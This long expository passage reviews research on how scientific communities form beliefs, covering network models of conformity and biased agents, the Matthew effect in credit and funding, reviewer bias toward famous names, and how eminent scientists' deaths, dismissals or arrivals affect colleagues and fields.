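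*Truth and Conformity on Networks* (Mohseni and Williams 2019) models people who announce opinions instead of sharing results. Everyone hears every announcement, and the links carry only social pressure, so the network's shape has an effect only through that pressure. A person's payoff from a statement is αP + (1 − α)N, where P is the probability she assigns to its being true, N is the share of her neighbours making the same statement, and α is how much she cares about the truth. Listeners know that speakers may be conforming, but not how much.

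By this formula, an outer member of a star network will contradict the hub only if she is more than 1/(2α) sure of her own view. If α is 0.6, she has to be more than 83 per cent sure, and if α is 0.5 or less, she will never contradict the hub. Others therefore learn very little from her agreement with the hub, and almost everyone in a large star is in her position. In a ring, each neighbour of a single dissenter has one neighbour on each side of the question, so both can say what they think.

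In Mohseni and Williams's simulations of groups of up to 20 people over 100 turns, the star network always did worst and the ring always did best. A star's unequal links are a great handicap when people are reluctant to contradict the hub, but not when people share only results. Mohseni and Williams also proved that every network eventually reaches the truth, whereas some of Weatherall and O'Connor's groups stayed wrong permanently. The proof assumes that some people care about almost nothing but the truth and that very strong evidence occasionally turns up. A research project with a deadline may end before such people or evidence can help.

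### A colleague who never yields to evidence

The people in these models change their beliefs when the evidence changes, even if they hide the change. In *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, Holman and Bruner added one person whose bias never changes. They concluded that this person alone prevents an otherwise honest community from ever converging on the truth.

Suppose the better of two treatments works for 60 per cent of patients and the other for 50 per cent, but one researcher always reports 65 per cent for the worse treatment. The honest researchers try both, prefer the better one and stop testing the other, so every new report on the worse treatment comes from the biased researcher. When his reports outnumber the honest ones by more than two to one, the average reported success rate for that treatment rises above 60 per cent. The honest researchers then return to it, find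 that it works less well and switch back, and this cycle can repeat for ever.

A biased hub can do this much sooner. Suppose there are ten researchers, one of them biased, and the nine honest ones each ran 100 trials of the worse treatment before giving it up. In a complete network, everyone sees all 900 honest trials, so the biased researcher needs about 1,800 reports to mislead them. As the hub of a wheel, he needs about 600, because each colleague sees only her own trials and those of two neighbours. As the hub of a star, he needs only 200 to mislead all nine at once, because each colleague sees no honest results except her own.

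Links between colleagues made Zollman's experimenters less reliable, but here they protect scientists. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) note in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* that Holman and Bruner reached the same conclusion about scientists who receive biased data. Holman and Bruner also considered letting scientists choose whom to trust. That would be hard in a star network, where a researcher who stopped trusting the hub would have nobody else to learn from.

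A hub can also mislead people without reporting anything false. Weatherall and colleagues simulated a propagandist who saw every scientist's results and passed on to policy makers only those that favoured the worse option. The policy makers also heard directly from some of the scientists. In many settings, the scientists correctly identified the better option while the policy makers became almost certain that the worse one was better.

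Suppose ten trials of a good treatment produce six successes and four failures. If each result shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, as in the royal family example, someone who sees all ten more than doubles the odds that the treatment is good. Someone who sees only the four failures cuts the odds to about a fifth. Policy makers in the simulations were harder to mislead when they listened to more scientists directly. Journalists could mislead people without meaning to, by trying to give both sides a fair hearing. A chief scientist who summarised every team's results for the project's funders could also mislead them by leaving out the results he thought were flukes.

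### Copying apparent success

Copying the colleague with the best results looks safer than copying the most famous one. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) tested this in simulations where nobody had any prestige. Between 20 and 200 simulated scientists studied an artificial world of three to eight variables, which followed regular patterns in some regions and were random noise elsewhere. Each scientist took measurements and built a theory, which was a small neural network that predicted the results. Over 300 rounds they exchanged data, and those whose theories fitted the data badly tended to copy parts of others' theories. Louis and Dubova ran 2,301 simulations with randomly chosen settings, including how strongly scientists preferred to copy the theories that looked best.

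They measured each theory's success in two ways. Perceived success was how well the theory fitted the data scientists had collected, which is all that real scientists can check. Actual success was how well it predicted a new sample from the part of the world its community studied.

Theories looked more successful than they were, and the gap widened as the world became more complex. The gap existed even when nobody copied anyone, but it was larger in communities with a strong preference for copying apparent success. That preference hardly changed the average theory's actual success (correlation −0.05), but it improved the worst quarter of theories (0.36) and made the best quarter worse (−0.57). Scientists who copied success abandoned bad theories quickly, but their theories became so similar that they were less likely to find an excellent one. Copying success is therefore better suited to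 a field that mainly needs to avoid bad work than to one that needs a single outstanding idea.

Louis and Dubova then searched for the settings that made theories look as successful as possible. These settings combined strong copying with the most flexible theories, which can fit random noise as well as real patterns. Compared with randomly chosen settings, they ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success but only the 32nd for actual success.

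Copying also became very unequal in these communities. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone's theories are copied equally often and approaches 1 if everyone copies the same person. It averaged 0.69 in the simulations. Louis and Dubova found values for citations in five real fields that ranged from 0.63 in genetics to 0.80 in astrophysics. The similarity is weak evidence that real scientists behave like the simulated ones, because citations are unequal for other reasons, such as the age of a paper. But the simulations show that a few people can become hubs without fame or an official position. Everyone in a given simulation had the same tendency to copy success, so the results don't show whether a few independent scientists would be enough to protect the rest.

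### Sharing a theory's predictions or support for it

Hearing which theory a colleague favours can also help, as it did in Hallgren and colleagues' simulation of the dispute between the phlogiston and oxygen theories. A second experiment tested whether a few well-informed people could change the minds of many who saw little of the evidence.

For 80 rounds, 24 simulated chemists saw evidence that favoured phlogiston, and they came to believe in it. Then the evidence changed to favour oxygen. Four chemists continued to see all of it, while the other 20 gave the decisive measurements only a hundredth of their normal weight. When the chemists shared their support for each theory, the 20 became almost certain of oxygen. When they kept their support private, the 20 did not reach that level of certainty in the remaining 520 rounds.

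Sharing only each theory's predictions made the 20 slightly better at predicting measurements but slower to accept oxygen than if nobody had communicated. This is probably because the shared predictions also updated the old theory, which then fitted the new evidence better. Sharing both support and predictions worked best for the 20, who accepted oxygen sooner and predicted more accurately than when they heard only about support.

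Hallgren and colleagues also found that the change of theory spread faster in a wheel whose hub was one of the four informed chemists than in a ring or a network of two clusters. This is the best case for a central scientist, since she had good evidence, changed her mind when the evidence changed, and told everyone. The simulation did not include a hub who held on to the old theory. Both theories were also available from the start, and nobody had to choose which experiments to run, so the simulation could not show whether early agreement would stop anyone from looking for a better theory.

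### When deference is reasonable

A scientist who checked every result she relied on would have no time for her own research. In the cascade example, deferring to the leader reduces each colleague's chance of error from 30 to 10 per cent and takes no work. People who refused to defer to anyone would be wrong more often as individuals, even if their independence helped the group.

Following the majority can also make a group more accurate. In a model by Zollman (2010), each person receives one piece of private evidence, announces an opinion and then adopts whichever opinion most of her neighbours hold. In some conditions this improves accuracy, because each person's opinion reflects evidence that the others have not seen. Weatherall and O'Connor accept the result but argue that it applies only when people cannot share information except by conforming. Scientists who can exchange data and collect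 more of it have less to gain from copying opinions.

The group also doesn't need everyone to think independently. Nine colleagues who each made up their minds before hearing the leader or one another would match her accuracy by majority vote. If she decided only when they split 5 to 4, the error rate would fall to about 5 per cent, half her rate when she decides alone. The other 16 could defer and save the effort. Whether it is worth having nine people check a leader who is usually right depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

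Deference works best when a decision has to rest on existing evidence and the leader's reliability is well established. An engineer whose bridges have stood for decades has earned trust about bridges. The case for trusting a scientist is weaker if her theories have fitted only the data collected so far, because Louis and Dubova's simulated scientists had records like that and systematically overrated themselves. The leader must also be willing to change her mind, and somebody has to keep producing evidence that could change it. A researcher can accept that the leader is probably right and still test the alternative if she has the means.

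## Cumulative advantage in recognition and funding

Testing an alternative to a leader's approach takes money, and funders usually want to know what an applicant has already achieved. Early success can therefore bring later success even to a scientist who is no better than her rivals. This is called cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew which says that those who have plenty will receive more. It can favour approaches as well as people, because a group that wins an early grant has results to show when it next applies.

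### Credit for the same work

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton described how eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for the same contribution. Few people object to good scientists getting more credit than poor ones, but this effect is separate from differences in quality, so detecting it requires holding the work fixed and changing only the name.

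Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates told her that when a famous scientist and an unknown one publish together, readers remember the famous name, and that when the two make the same discovery independently, the famous one usually gets the credit. Early in his career, one physicist was irritated when famous people got credit for things he had also worked out, and later he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton found this testimony believable because the laureates were describing an unfairness that benefited them, but interviews cannot show how large the effect is.

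Merton noted that research centres with a record of excellence receive far more resources than others, and that their prestige attracts the most promising students. Six American universities awarded 22 per cent of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 per cent of the doctorates held by future Nobel laureates. Cumulative advantage would produce such figures, but so would skill at selecting the best students.

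### Two equal approaches and an urn

Suppose two approaches are equally good and each starts with one grant. Each new grant goes to an approach with a probability equal to its share of past grants. This is like repeatedly drawing a ball from an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball, and putting it back with another of the same colour.

Red has an even chance of winning the first new grant. If it does, it holds two grants out of three and has a two-thirds chance of winning the next. The chance that red wins both is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. Blue has the same chance of winning both, which leaves a one-third chance that each wins one. After three new grants, red has four possible totals, each with a probability of one quarter. The pattern continues, so when there are 100 grants in total, red is equally likely to hold any number from 1 to 99.

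In the long run, red's share of the money is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Red and blue each have a 10 per cent chance of ending up with more than 90 per cent, so there is a 20 per cent chance that one approach will dominate to that extent, although neither is better. If a coin toss had decided every grant, the chance of such a lopsided result after 100 grants would have been practically zero.

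The early draws matter most. Once there are 1,000 grants, one more changes the shares by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the split that luck has produced by then tends to last. Someone who arrived late would see one approach receiving a steady 90 per cent of the funding and might well take this as a judgement on its quality. If each approach begins with ten grants instead of one, the chance that either ends with more than 90 per cent of the funding falls from one in five to less than one in 100,000.

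If the feedback is proportional, the smaller approach always wins another grant eventually. Stronger feedback can end its funding permanently. Suppose the chance of winning is proportional to the square of an approach's past grants. An approach with two grants against one then has a four-in-five chance of winning the next, compared with two in three under proportional feedback. With three against one, its chance is nine in ten. Eventually, one approach wins every remaining grant. If each starts with one grant, there is a 54 per cent chance that whichever wins the first new grant also wins all the others. Such strong feedback is plausible where an approach needs a minimum amount of money to produce anything, or where a single committee tends to back whichever approach is ahead. If the feedback is weaker than proportional, the shares move back towards half each.

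Many models of citation use the proportional rule, under which new papers cite old ones in proportion to the citations they already have. Heesen (2016), in *Academic superstars*, points out that these models explain how an existing difference grows but not where it came from. The difference came from a lucky draw in the urn, but in science it could also have come from better work, and distinguishing luck from better work takes a different kind of evidence.

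### Prizes and older papers

A prize can improve a scientist's later papers by paying for better equipment and attracting better students, but it cannot improve papers already in print. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) used this fact to isolate the effect of reputation. They studied American life scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a major honour that also brings a large research budget. They paired 3,636 papers that these scientists had published before their appointment with papers by winners of early-career prizes. The papers in each pair came from the same journal and year, and their citations had followed almost the same path until the appointment.

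Across all the pairs, the honour brought only a slight rise in citations, which soon faded. Papers that were at least two years old showed no visible gain. Those from the year just before the appointment gained 24 extra citations over ten years, while their counterparts averaged 68 in total. The gain is enough to move a paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st.

The gain was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and was concentrated in papers that covered newer topics or drew on distant fields. Younger and less eminent winners also gained more. Reputation therefore seems to matter most when readers have little else to judge a paper by. For established work, Azoulay and colleagues found an effect much too weak to produce a process like the urn.

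### Just above and just below the line

The evidence is stronger for funding. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch programme that ranks recent PhDs by review score and gives about €250,000 to everyone above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off had nearly identical scores, so which of them won was close to random.

Twenty-six per cent of the narrow winners later won a mid-career grant from the same programme, compared with 10 per cent of the narrow losers. Over eight years, excluding the first grant, the narrow winners received more than twice as much money from major Dutch and European grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. They were also more likely to become full professors (28 per cent against 19). Yet the first grant had no detectable effect on their publications or citations, so better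 results do not seem to explain their later success.

Only 40 per cent of the earlier losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59 per cent of the earlier winners, and this was not because the losers had left academia or moved abroad. Among those who did apply, about 44 per cent of the earlier winners succeeded, compared with only 25 per cent of the earlier losers. Bol and colleagues could not tell whether the first grant had impressed reviewers or the money had given winners time to write better proposals. They suggested that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost nothing.

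*Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), has since reported the effect across multiple funders and countries, though it was much smaller than in the Dutch figures. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, 20 per cent of early winners won a later grant, compared with 18 per cent of early losers. Winners gained mainly by applying more often, and reviewers did not score them higher. The Dutch figures are therefore probably near the upper end, and discouragement looks like a more general cause than favouritism.

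### One manuscript, two names

Reviewers can be strongly influenced by a name, however. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, ran an experiment with a finance paper by two of their own number, Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute. The editor of a finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. For the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript then showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. The 313 reviewers in these groups made the following recommendations:

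| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Laureate | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

The laureate's name also raised reviewers' ratings of whether the data supported the conclusions. Reviewers could defend some deference to a laureate on matters they cannot check, but they had the paper and could assess this for themselves.

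In practice, reviewers often know the author's name before they agree to review. When the invitation named the laureate, 38.5 per cent of those who replied agreed to review, compared with 30.7 per cent when it named no author. Naming the novice did not significantly reduce the share who agreed, and the reviewers who agreed despite seeing the novice's name were more lenient. As a result, the novice did not do significantly worse than an anonymous author, while the laureate kept his advantage.

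Huber and colleagues tested only one paper, in one field, with an extreme difference in fame. Card and DellaVigna found the opposite tendency at economics journals. Referees and editors seemed to hold prolific authors to a higher standard, since their papers needed more citations to have the same chance of an invitation to revise as papers by less prolific authors. Card and DellaVigna also asked specialists whether prolific authors get more citations than their papers deserve, and found no sign of it. Reviewers therefore do not always favour famous names, although the experiment shows how strong that preference can be.

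### Giving prolific authors more of the reviewing

Reviewers also have preferences about topics. In *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions*, Heesen and Romeijn describe a known tendency among journal editors to favour more prominent research programmes. If the people who publish most also do most of the judging, their preferences could shape what everyone else works on.

Several large AI conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more papers. The aim is to share out a growing workload and discourage excessive submissions. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (October 2026), Lu, Bao and colleagues simulated a possible side effect. Their model has 100 scientists, whose interests are points on a flat map of topics. Five prolific scientists submit an average of 20 papers each per round and begin with very similar interests. The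 other 95 submit an average of two each and begin widely scattered. Each round then works as follows:

1. Each paper gets three reviewers. Scientists are more likely to review papers close to their own interests and, under the reviewing rule, more likely to review if they have submitted a lot.
2. Reviewers score the papers. Distance from the reviewer's interests lowers a score much more than distance from the author's expertise, which stands for lower quality.
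3. The top quarter of papers get in.
4. Scientists move towards the topics of the papers they have just written, and an accepted paper pulls them ten times as strongly as a rejected one. Their taste as reviewers follows.

Without the rule, the five prolific scientists make up 5 per cent of the available reviewers. Under its strongest version, they have about 34 per cent of the reviewing weight before any matching by topic, the same as their share of the submissions. Accepted papers then cluster more tightly around the topics these five prefer. Other scientists gradually move towards those topics because their papers get accepted there, and the variety of interests in the community shrinks faster, even though no reviewer in the model sets out to exclude anyone.

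Lu and colleagues offer the model as an illustration that this can happen, not as a prediction. They acknowledge that its map has only two dimensions and that they set its parameters by hand. They did not try to measure the reviewing policy's real effect, because the policy is recent and coincided with the boom in large language models. They did find that attention in computer science had narrowed. In 7.2 million papers, the Gini coefficient for how unevenly papers are spread across keywords rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017. The policy is too new to explain most of that rise.

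Two of the model's assumptions probably matter a great deal. Reviewers care far more about their own tastes than about quality, and the five prolific scientists agree with one another from the start. If five prolific authors with different interests did a third of the reviewing, they would presumably pull the field in several directions and narrow it less.

### Whether reputation is a good guide

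Merton saw a benefit in unequal credit, because nobody can read everything and an eminent name can get an important finding noticed sooner. According to studies he cited, a chemist read only about 0.5 per cent of the articles in chemistry journals, and psychologists chose 15 to 23 per cent of the articles they read by who had written them. One laureate who had helped a student with a paper said he faced a dilemma, because perhaps nobody would read it without his name, but adding his name would leave the student with too little of the credit.

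The philosopher Michael Strevens went further in *The Role of the Matthew Effect in Science* (2006), arguing that the effect allocates credit fairly, contrary to what scientists believe. *When journal editors play favorites* distinguishes two kinds of bias that editors may have and shows that one improves the quality of what they publish, but it still counts the bias as an injustice to some authors.

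These defences are weaker if eminence often comes from luck. Heesen proves that it can, even when some scientists really are better than others. Suppose 1,000 scientists attempt five experiments each, and those who succeed in all five become eminent. Ten are good and succeed 80 per cent of the time, while the other 990 are average and succeed 60 per cent of the time. About three good scientists and 77 average ones will become eminent, so only about 4 per cent of the eminent scientists are good. The result depends on how rare good scientists are. If 100 of the 1,000 were good, they would make up about a third of the eminent group.

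Another round of experiments would help to tell good scientists from lucky ones, since a good scientist has a 33 per cent chance of another five successes and an average one only 8 per cent. But if the newly eminent scientists get better laboratories, their later success no longer shows who was good to begin with. Heesen concludes that nobody can tell competent eminent scientists from lucky ones by their records, and therefore that nobody can show that concentrating attention on eminent scientists is beneficial overall.

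That may be right about individuals but too pessimistic about groups. Dutch applicants with higher review scores had more publications and citations both before and after the competition, so the scores reflected real differences. Yet the €180,000 gap between narrow winners and narrow losers, which merit does not explain, was 40 per cent as large as the gap between the best and worst applicants. Merit and luck both seem to matter substantially, at least in that programme.

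Reputation is a safer guide to what to read than to what to fund. Merton mentions that Gregor Mendel was so disappointed by the response to his papers on heredity that he refused to publish his later results. Biologists were eventually able to rediscover the papers because they were in print. If an unknown scientist's experiment isn't done because funders passed over it, there is no paper to rediscover.

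## What colleagues gain from an eminent scientist

Giving eminent scientists extra money is easier to defend if contact with them or their ideas also improves other people's work. These gains, called spillovers, are hard to measure because good scientists choose good collaborators, who might have done just as well without them. Economists have therefore studied events that separate scientists from their colleagues for unrelated reasons, such as sudden deaths and political dismissals.

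A colleague can gain in several ways, and each predicts a different pattern of losses if the scientist disappears:

| What colleagues get from her | Who should lose most when she is gone |
|---|---|
| Ideas and criticism | People working on similar problems, wherever they are, even in papers she had no part in |
| Skills the team lacks | Close and recent collaborators, until they find a replacement |
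| Introductions | Colleagues of someone who connects otherwise separate groups |
| Funding | Her former students, and colleagues of someone with influence over grants |
| Reputation | Her department, when it next recruits |

How an eminent scientist helps her colleagues affects how much science as a whole loses when she dies. If she mainly steers grants towards her friends, the money goes to other people after her death, and science may lose little. The loss is greater if she supplies ideas that nobody else has.

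### After a sudden death

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, listed 10,349 eminent American life scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession. They found 112 who had died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. These 112 had written papers with 5,267 American medical school faculty members, an average of 47 each. Azoulay and colleagues matched nearly all of these coauthors with coauthors of eminent scientists who were still alive. The people in each pair were at similar career stages and had similar publication records up to the death.

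Azoulay and colleagues weighted each paper by how often other papers cite its journal. By this measure, the coauthors' output fell by 8.2 per cent after the eminent scientist died, and by about 5 per cent when papers written with that scientist were excluded. The decline grew slowly, became clear after three or four years and showed no sign of reversing, which makes grief an unlikely explanation. Across 47 coauthors, a fall of 5 to 8 per cent equals the entire output of two to four of them.

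Unfinished joint projects cannot explain much of this. The average coauthor had written fewer than three papers with the scientist, the last of them nine years before the death. Coauthors with ten or more joint papers, or with a recent one, did not lose significantly more than the rest.

There was also little evidence that coauthors gained through the scientist's help with funding or introductions. They did not lose significantly more if the scientist had recently sat on a grant panel at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, or had connected many other scientists. The size of the scientist's own grants made no clear difference, and former students did not lose significantly more than others. Coauthors of the most heavily cited scientists lost about 11 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the others, but this difference was only marginally significant.

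To test whether shared ideas mattered, Azoulay and colleagues compared the subject keywords on each person's papers, excluding joint papers. Their estimates imply that the quarter of coauthors with the most overlap lost about 17 per cent, and everyone else 6 or 7 per cent. Their text gives 12.2 per cent for the first group, but that seems to be only the loss beyond everyone else's. Working at the same institution made no detectable difference.

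Shared ideas therefore explain these data best, but the evidence is not strong. The keyword result only just reached significance, and when Azoulay and colleagues divided the coauthors into four groups, they could not distinguish the groups statistically. They also could not test for some favours, such as speaking to a journal editor on a coauthor's behalf. And they followed only collaborators, whereas Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that outsiders publish more in a field after such a death.

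### Helpful scientists and productive ones

Not all eminent scientists have time to read their colleagues' drafts. In *Reconceptualizing Stars*, Oettl (2012) measured scientists' helpfulness by how often authors in a leading immunology journal thanked them in acknowledgements. He then followed the coauthors of 149 deceased immunologists. Of the immunologists, 35 had been both highly productive and highly helpful, 28 only highly helpful, 17 only highly productive, and 69 neither.

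Oettl used the deaths of the 69 as the baseline. Relative to it, the quality of coauthors' output fell by 16 per cent after the death of someone both productive and helpful, and by 14 per cent when the person was only helpful. The number of papers did not fall. When someone who was only productive died, their coauthors did no worse than the baseline group. Criticism and advice mattered more than sharing materials or running tests, which again suggests that colleagues gain mainly from ideas.

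With only 17 people in the productive but unhelpful group, Oettl could easily have missed a moderate effect. Authors may also thank powerful people out of politeness. Still, scientists' citations were only weakly correlated with how much other people thanked them for help (0.17 in 1995).

### Dismissals and appointments

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists from German universities. Some departments lost many more people than others, for reasons unrelated to the research of those who stayed. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer Effects in Science*, followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938, and found no sign that losing local colleagues, even very distinguished ones, made the remaining scientists less productive. A working-paper version reported that professors' output depended strongly on the quality of their coauthors,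 and that good departments mattered a great deal for PhD students.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *How stars matter*, followed 140 North American departments of evolutionary biology from 1980 to 2008. During that time, 106 of them recruited an eminent scientist. Output per scientist then rose by about 46 per cent, not counting the eminent scientist's own. Most of the rise came from scientists hired after the eminent scientist, whose citation records were on average 64 per cent stronger than those of scientists hired before. Scientists who were already in the department did no better on average.

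But people who had cited the newcomer's work, about 9 per cent of the existing staff, nearly doubled their output. Everyone else's output fell by an estimated 16 per cent, which could be due to chance. If the fall was real, the existing staff lost more output in total than they gained, because those who gained started from a low level and were far outnumbered by the rest. Much of the gain seems to have come from papers written with the newcomer. When Agrawal and colleagues allowed for the number of joint papers, the estimated gain shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

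Agrawal and colleagues offer a model of how an eminent scientist could harm people in other subjects without meaning to. A department has a fixed number of posts and appoints the best applicants. The eminent scientist's arrival attracts better applicants in every subject, but especially in her own, so more of the posts go to her subject. Someone in another subject may get better new colleagues but fewer who understand his work.

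These results are weaker evidence of causation than those from sudden deaths, because scientists choose where to move and may prefer departments that are already improving. Agrawal and colleagues found no rise in output before the arrivals, and no matching rise in developmental biology at the same universities, which makes a general improvement less likely. But the newcomer may have negotiated the new posts as a condition of coming. Most recruits also came from other universities, so some of the department's gain was a loss elsewhere.

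Recruitment may matter over longer periods too. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Waldinger found in a later study that the dismissals greatly reduced departments' output by making it harder to recruit other successful scientists. Moser, Voena and Waldinger found in *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention* that American patenting rose by 31 per cent in the fields of émigré chemists, compared with the fields of other German chemists. The émigrés attracted new researchers to those fields but did not make established inventors more productive.

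### Why the estimates differ

Waldinger's finding conflicts less with *Superstar Extinction* than it first appears. Waldinger looked for effects within departments, but only about 12 per cent of the coauthors in *Superstar Extinction* worked at the same institution as the scientist who died. Research teams were also smaller in the 1930s, so professors probably depended less on one another, and those who were dismissed could still write to their former colleagues.

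Oettl's 16 per cent can't be compared directly with the 8 per cent in the American study by Azoulay and colleagues. That study compared losing an eminent coauthor with losing nobody, whereas Oettl compared it with losing an ordinary coauthor.

When an eminent scientist left one of the evolutionary biology departments, the output of those who remained fell by about 21 per cent, but an eminent scientist's arrival did not raise colleagues' output on average. Colleagues may need to work together for years before they gain much from one another.

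A newer study of deaths separates ideas from skills. Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, examined 9,263 pairings between coauthors and 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. They judged how similar two people's expertise was by the journals in which each had published, and compared the other coauthors with those at a middling distance:

| Coauthor's expertise | Number of papers | Output weighted by journal |
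|---|---|---|
| Closest 40 per cent | 11% lower | 18% lower |
| Most distant 15 per cent | 13.5% lower | no significant difference |

The middle group published about as many papers as before. Si and Wang suggest that close colleagues had lost a source of ideas, while distant colleagues had lost a skill that was hard to replace. If so, *Superstar Extinction* understated the importance of skills, because a specialist from another field may be irreplaceable even to a colleague who wrote only one or two papers with them.

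When Si and Wang measured similarity by citations instead of journals, distant coauthors still published fewer papers, but the extra loss among close coauthors mostly disappeared. They argue that the citation measures sort people less accurately. That is plausible, but the evidence that shared ideas matter still depends on how researchers measure similarity.

Si and Wang also found no significant extra loss among close colleagues at the same institution, possibly because the survivors took over laboratory space, students and internal grants they had previously competed for. These gains could have hidden a loss of ideas, and something similar may have happened in German departments after 1933.

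Part of what people gain from an eminent colleague may be what they would gain from any good one. Balzer and Benlahlou (2026), in *Strategic Interactions in Science and Technology Networks*, analysed publications and patents in cancer research and found that scientists produced more when they were more central in the network of coauthors. Scientists who did not work with prominent colleagues also benefited from working with productive ones.

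### Who benefits from a leader's help

A leader's help can make her own approach look better than it is. Suppose two alignment teams follow equally promising approaches, and each would produce 100 useful results a year without help. The chief scientist's advice raises the output of the team that shares her approach by a fifth, so losing it would cut that team's output by about 17 per cent. Her advice does nothing for the other team. After three years the teams have produced 360 and 300 results. A committee that compared these totals might move staff to the first team because its approach seemed more productive, although the whole difference came from her advice.

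Complete indifference to the other team is an extreme case. In *Superstar Extinction*, coauthors whose work overlapped less with the eminent scientist's still lost 6 or 7 per cent, so such a scientist can help people outside her immediate subject. But all of them had written at least one paper with her. Those who had appeared with her only in the middle of the author list, where contact is likely to be slight, lost nothing overall. A team whose approach she thinks mistaken might have even less contact with her.

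Her reputation could help that team more than her ideas do. In evolutionary biology, the citation records of new recruits improved by the equivalent of about five citation-weighted papers in the eminent newcomer's subject and about four outside it. A famous chief scientist might therefore attract excellent people to approaches she does not share, provided she gives them posts.

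## What happens to a field when an eminent scientist dies

After an eminent scientist dies, her former coauthors tend to publish less. But most people who work on her subject never wrote a paper with her, and her death may affect them differently. They may miss her ideas, or they may find it easier to get attention for their own. The physicist Max Planck expected new ideas to benefit. He wrote that a new scientific truth "does not triumph by convincing its opponents" but wins because they eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Scientists usually quote this as the joke that science advances one funeral at a time, and historians call it Planck's principle.

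Planck's remark makes two claims, that older scientists may cling to the theories they grew up with and that a field may have to wait for them to die before it can change. Either could be true without the other. A few stubborn old scientists do little harm if everybody ignores them, and an open-minded one can still hold a field back if other people are reluctant to compete with her.

### Older scientists and new theories

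Most early tests examined whether older scientists were slower to accept a revolutionary theory. Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) studied British scientists after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Among those who had accepted evolution by 1869, age did not affect how soon they accepted it. The small minority who still rejected it were, on average, almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. A study described in Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities, tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence on their acceptance of evolution.

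In geology, older scientists were at first more willing than younger ones to accept that continents move, the opposite of what Planck would have predicted. Among 96 North American earth scientists, those who had accepted the idea by 1963 had been in the profession an average of 19 years longer than those who had not. Younger scientists began to accept it more readily than older ones only after strong evidence arrived in 1966 and 1967. Supporting an unpopular theory can damage a career, but a senior scientist with a secure post risks less by doing so.

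The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues from such cases that good arguments soon persuade the vast majority of scientists. Plate tectonics, for example, went from speculation to the textbooks in about a dozen years. But these tests include only theories that were eventually accepted, so they would miss any good theory that senior scientists had stopped altogether. Revolutions are also rare, and Azoulay and colleagues point out in their 2019 study of scientists' deaths that scientists who resist a revolution already under way have a lot to lose. Eminent scientists may have more influence over everyday research, where nobody has decisive evidence and several approaches compete for attention.

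### Comparing subfields before and after a death

Azoulay and colleagues began with 12,935 eminent American life scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession. They chose people with exceptional grants, citations or patents, members of the national academies, and younger scientists who had won major early awards. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. At least 185 died suddenly, and 229 after a long illness.

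A field has no official boundary, so Azoulay and colleagues drew small subfields around individual papers:

1. They took every paper from the scientist's last five years that listed the scientist as last author, the position that life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory.
2. For each of these papers, an algorithm in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, found other papers on similar topics. It compares titles, abstracts and subject keywords, and ignores who cites or works with whom. The resulting set of papers formed one subfield.
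3. They then looked for papers in the same journal and year whose last author was an eminent scientist still alive. They kept those with a similar number of authors and citations, and a last author within five years of the dead scientist's age, and drew subfields around them in the same way.
4. They counted the papers published each year in every subfield, leaving out the eminent scientist's own. They separated papers by collaborators, meaning anyone who had ever published with the scientist, from papers by everyone else.

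For example, the biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, was last author on 12 papers in his final five years, so he accounts for 12 subfields. One, on how yeast forms spores, contains 72 related papers. A matched subfield began with a paper on hepatitis C published in the same journal, *Science*, in the same year.

Of the 34,218 subfields, 3,076 were associated with the 452 scientists who died and 31,142 with 5,809 living ones. The average subfield had about 76 papers by the year of the death, and the scientist's collaborators had written roughly 11 per cent of them.

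Azoulay and colleagues modelled the expected number of papers in a subfield in a given year as

exp(β₁ × After + β₂ × After × Loss + subfield age + calendar year + the subfield's usual level).

After is 1 from the year following the death and 0 before then, and each matched subfield uses the same date as its counterpart. Loss is 1 for a subfield whose scientist died and 0 for a matched one. β₁ measures any change common to both groups, and β₂ measures the additional change in subfields whose scientist died. The additional proportional change is e^β₂ − 1. For collaborators' papers, β₂ was −0.232, a fall of 20.7 per cent.

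These percentages compare output with that of the matched subfields and do not measure growth over time. Activity in both groups peaked about two years before the death and then declined. If outsiders' output fell from 100 papers to 80 in the matched subfields, but only to 87 where the scientist had died, the model would show a rise of about 9 per cent, because 87 is about 9 per cent more than 80.

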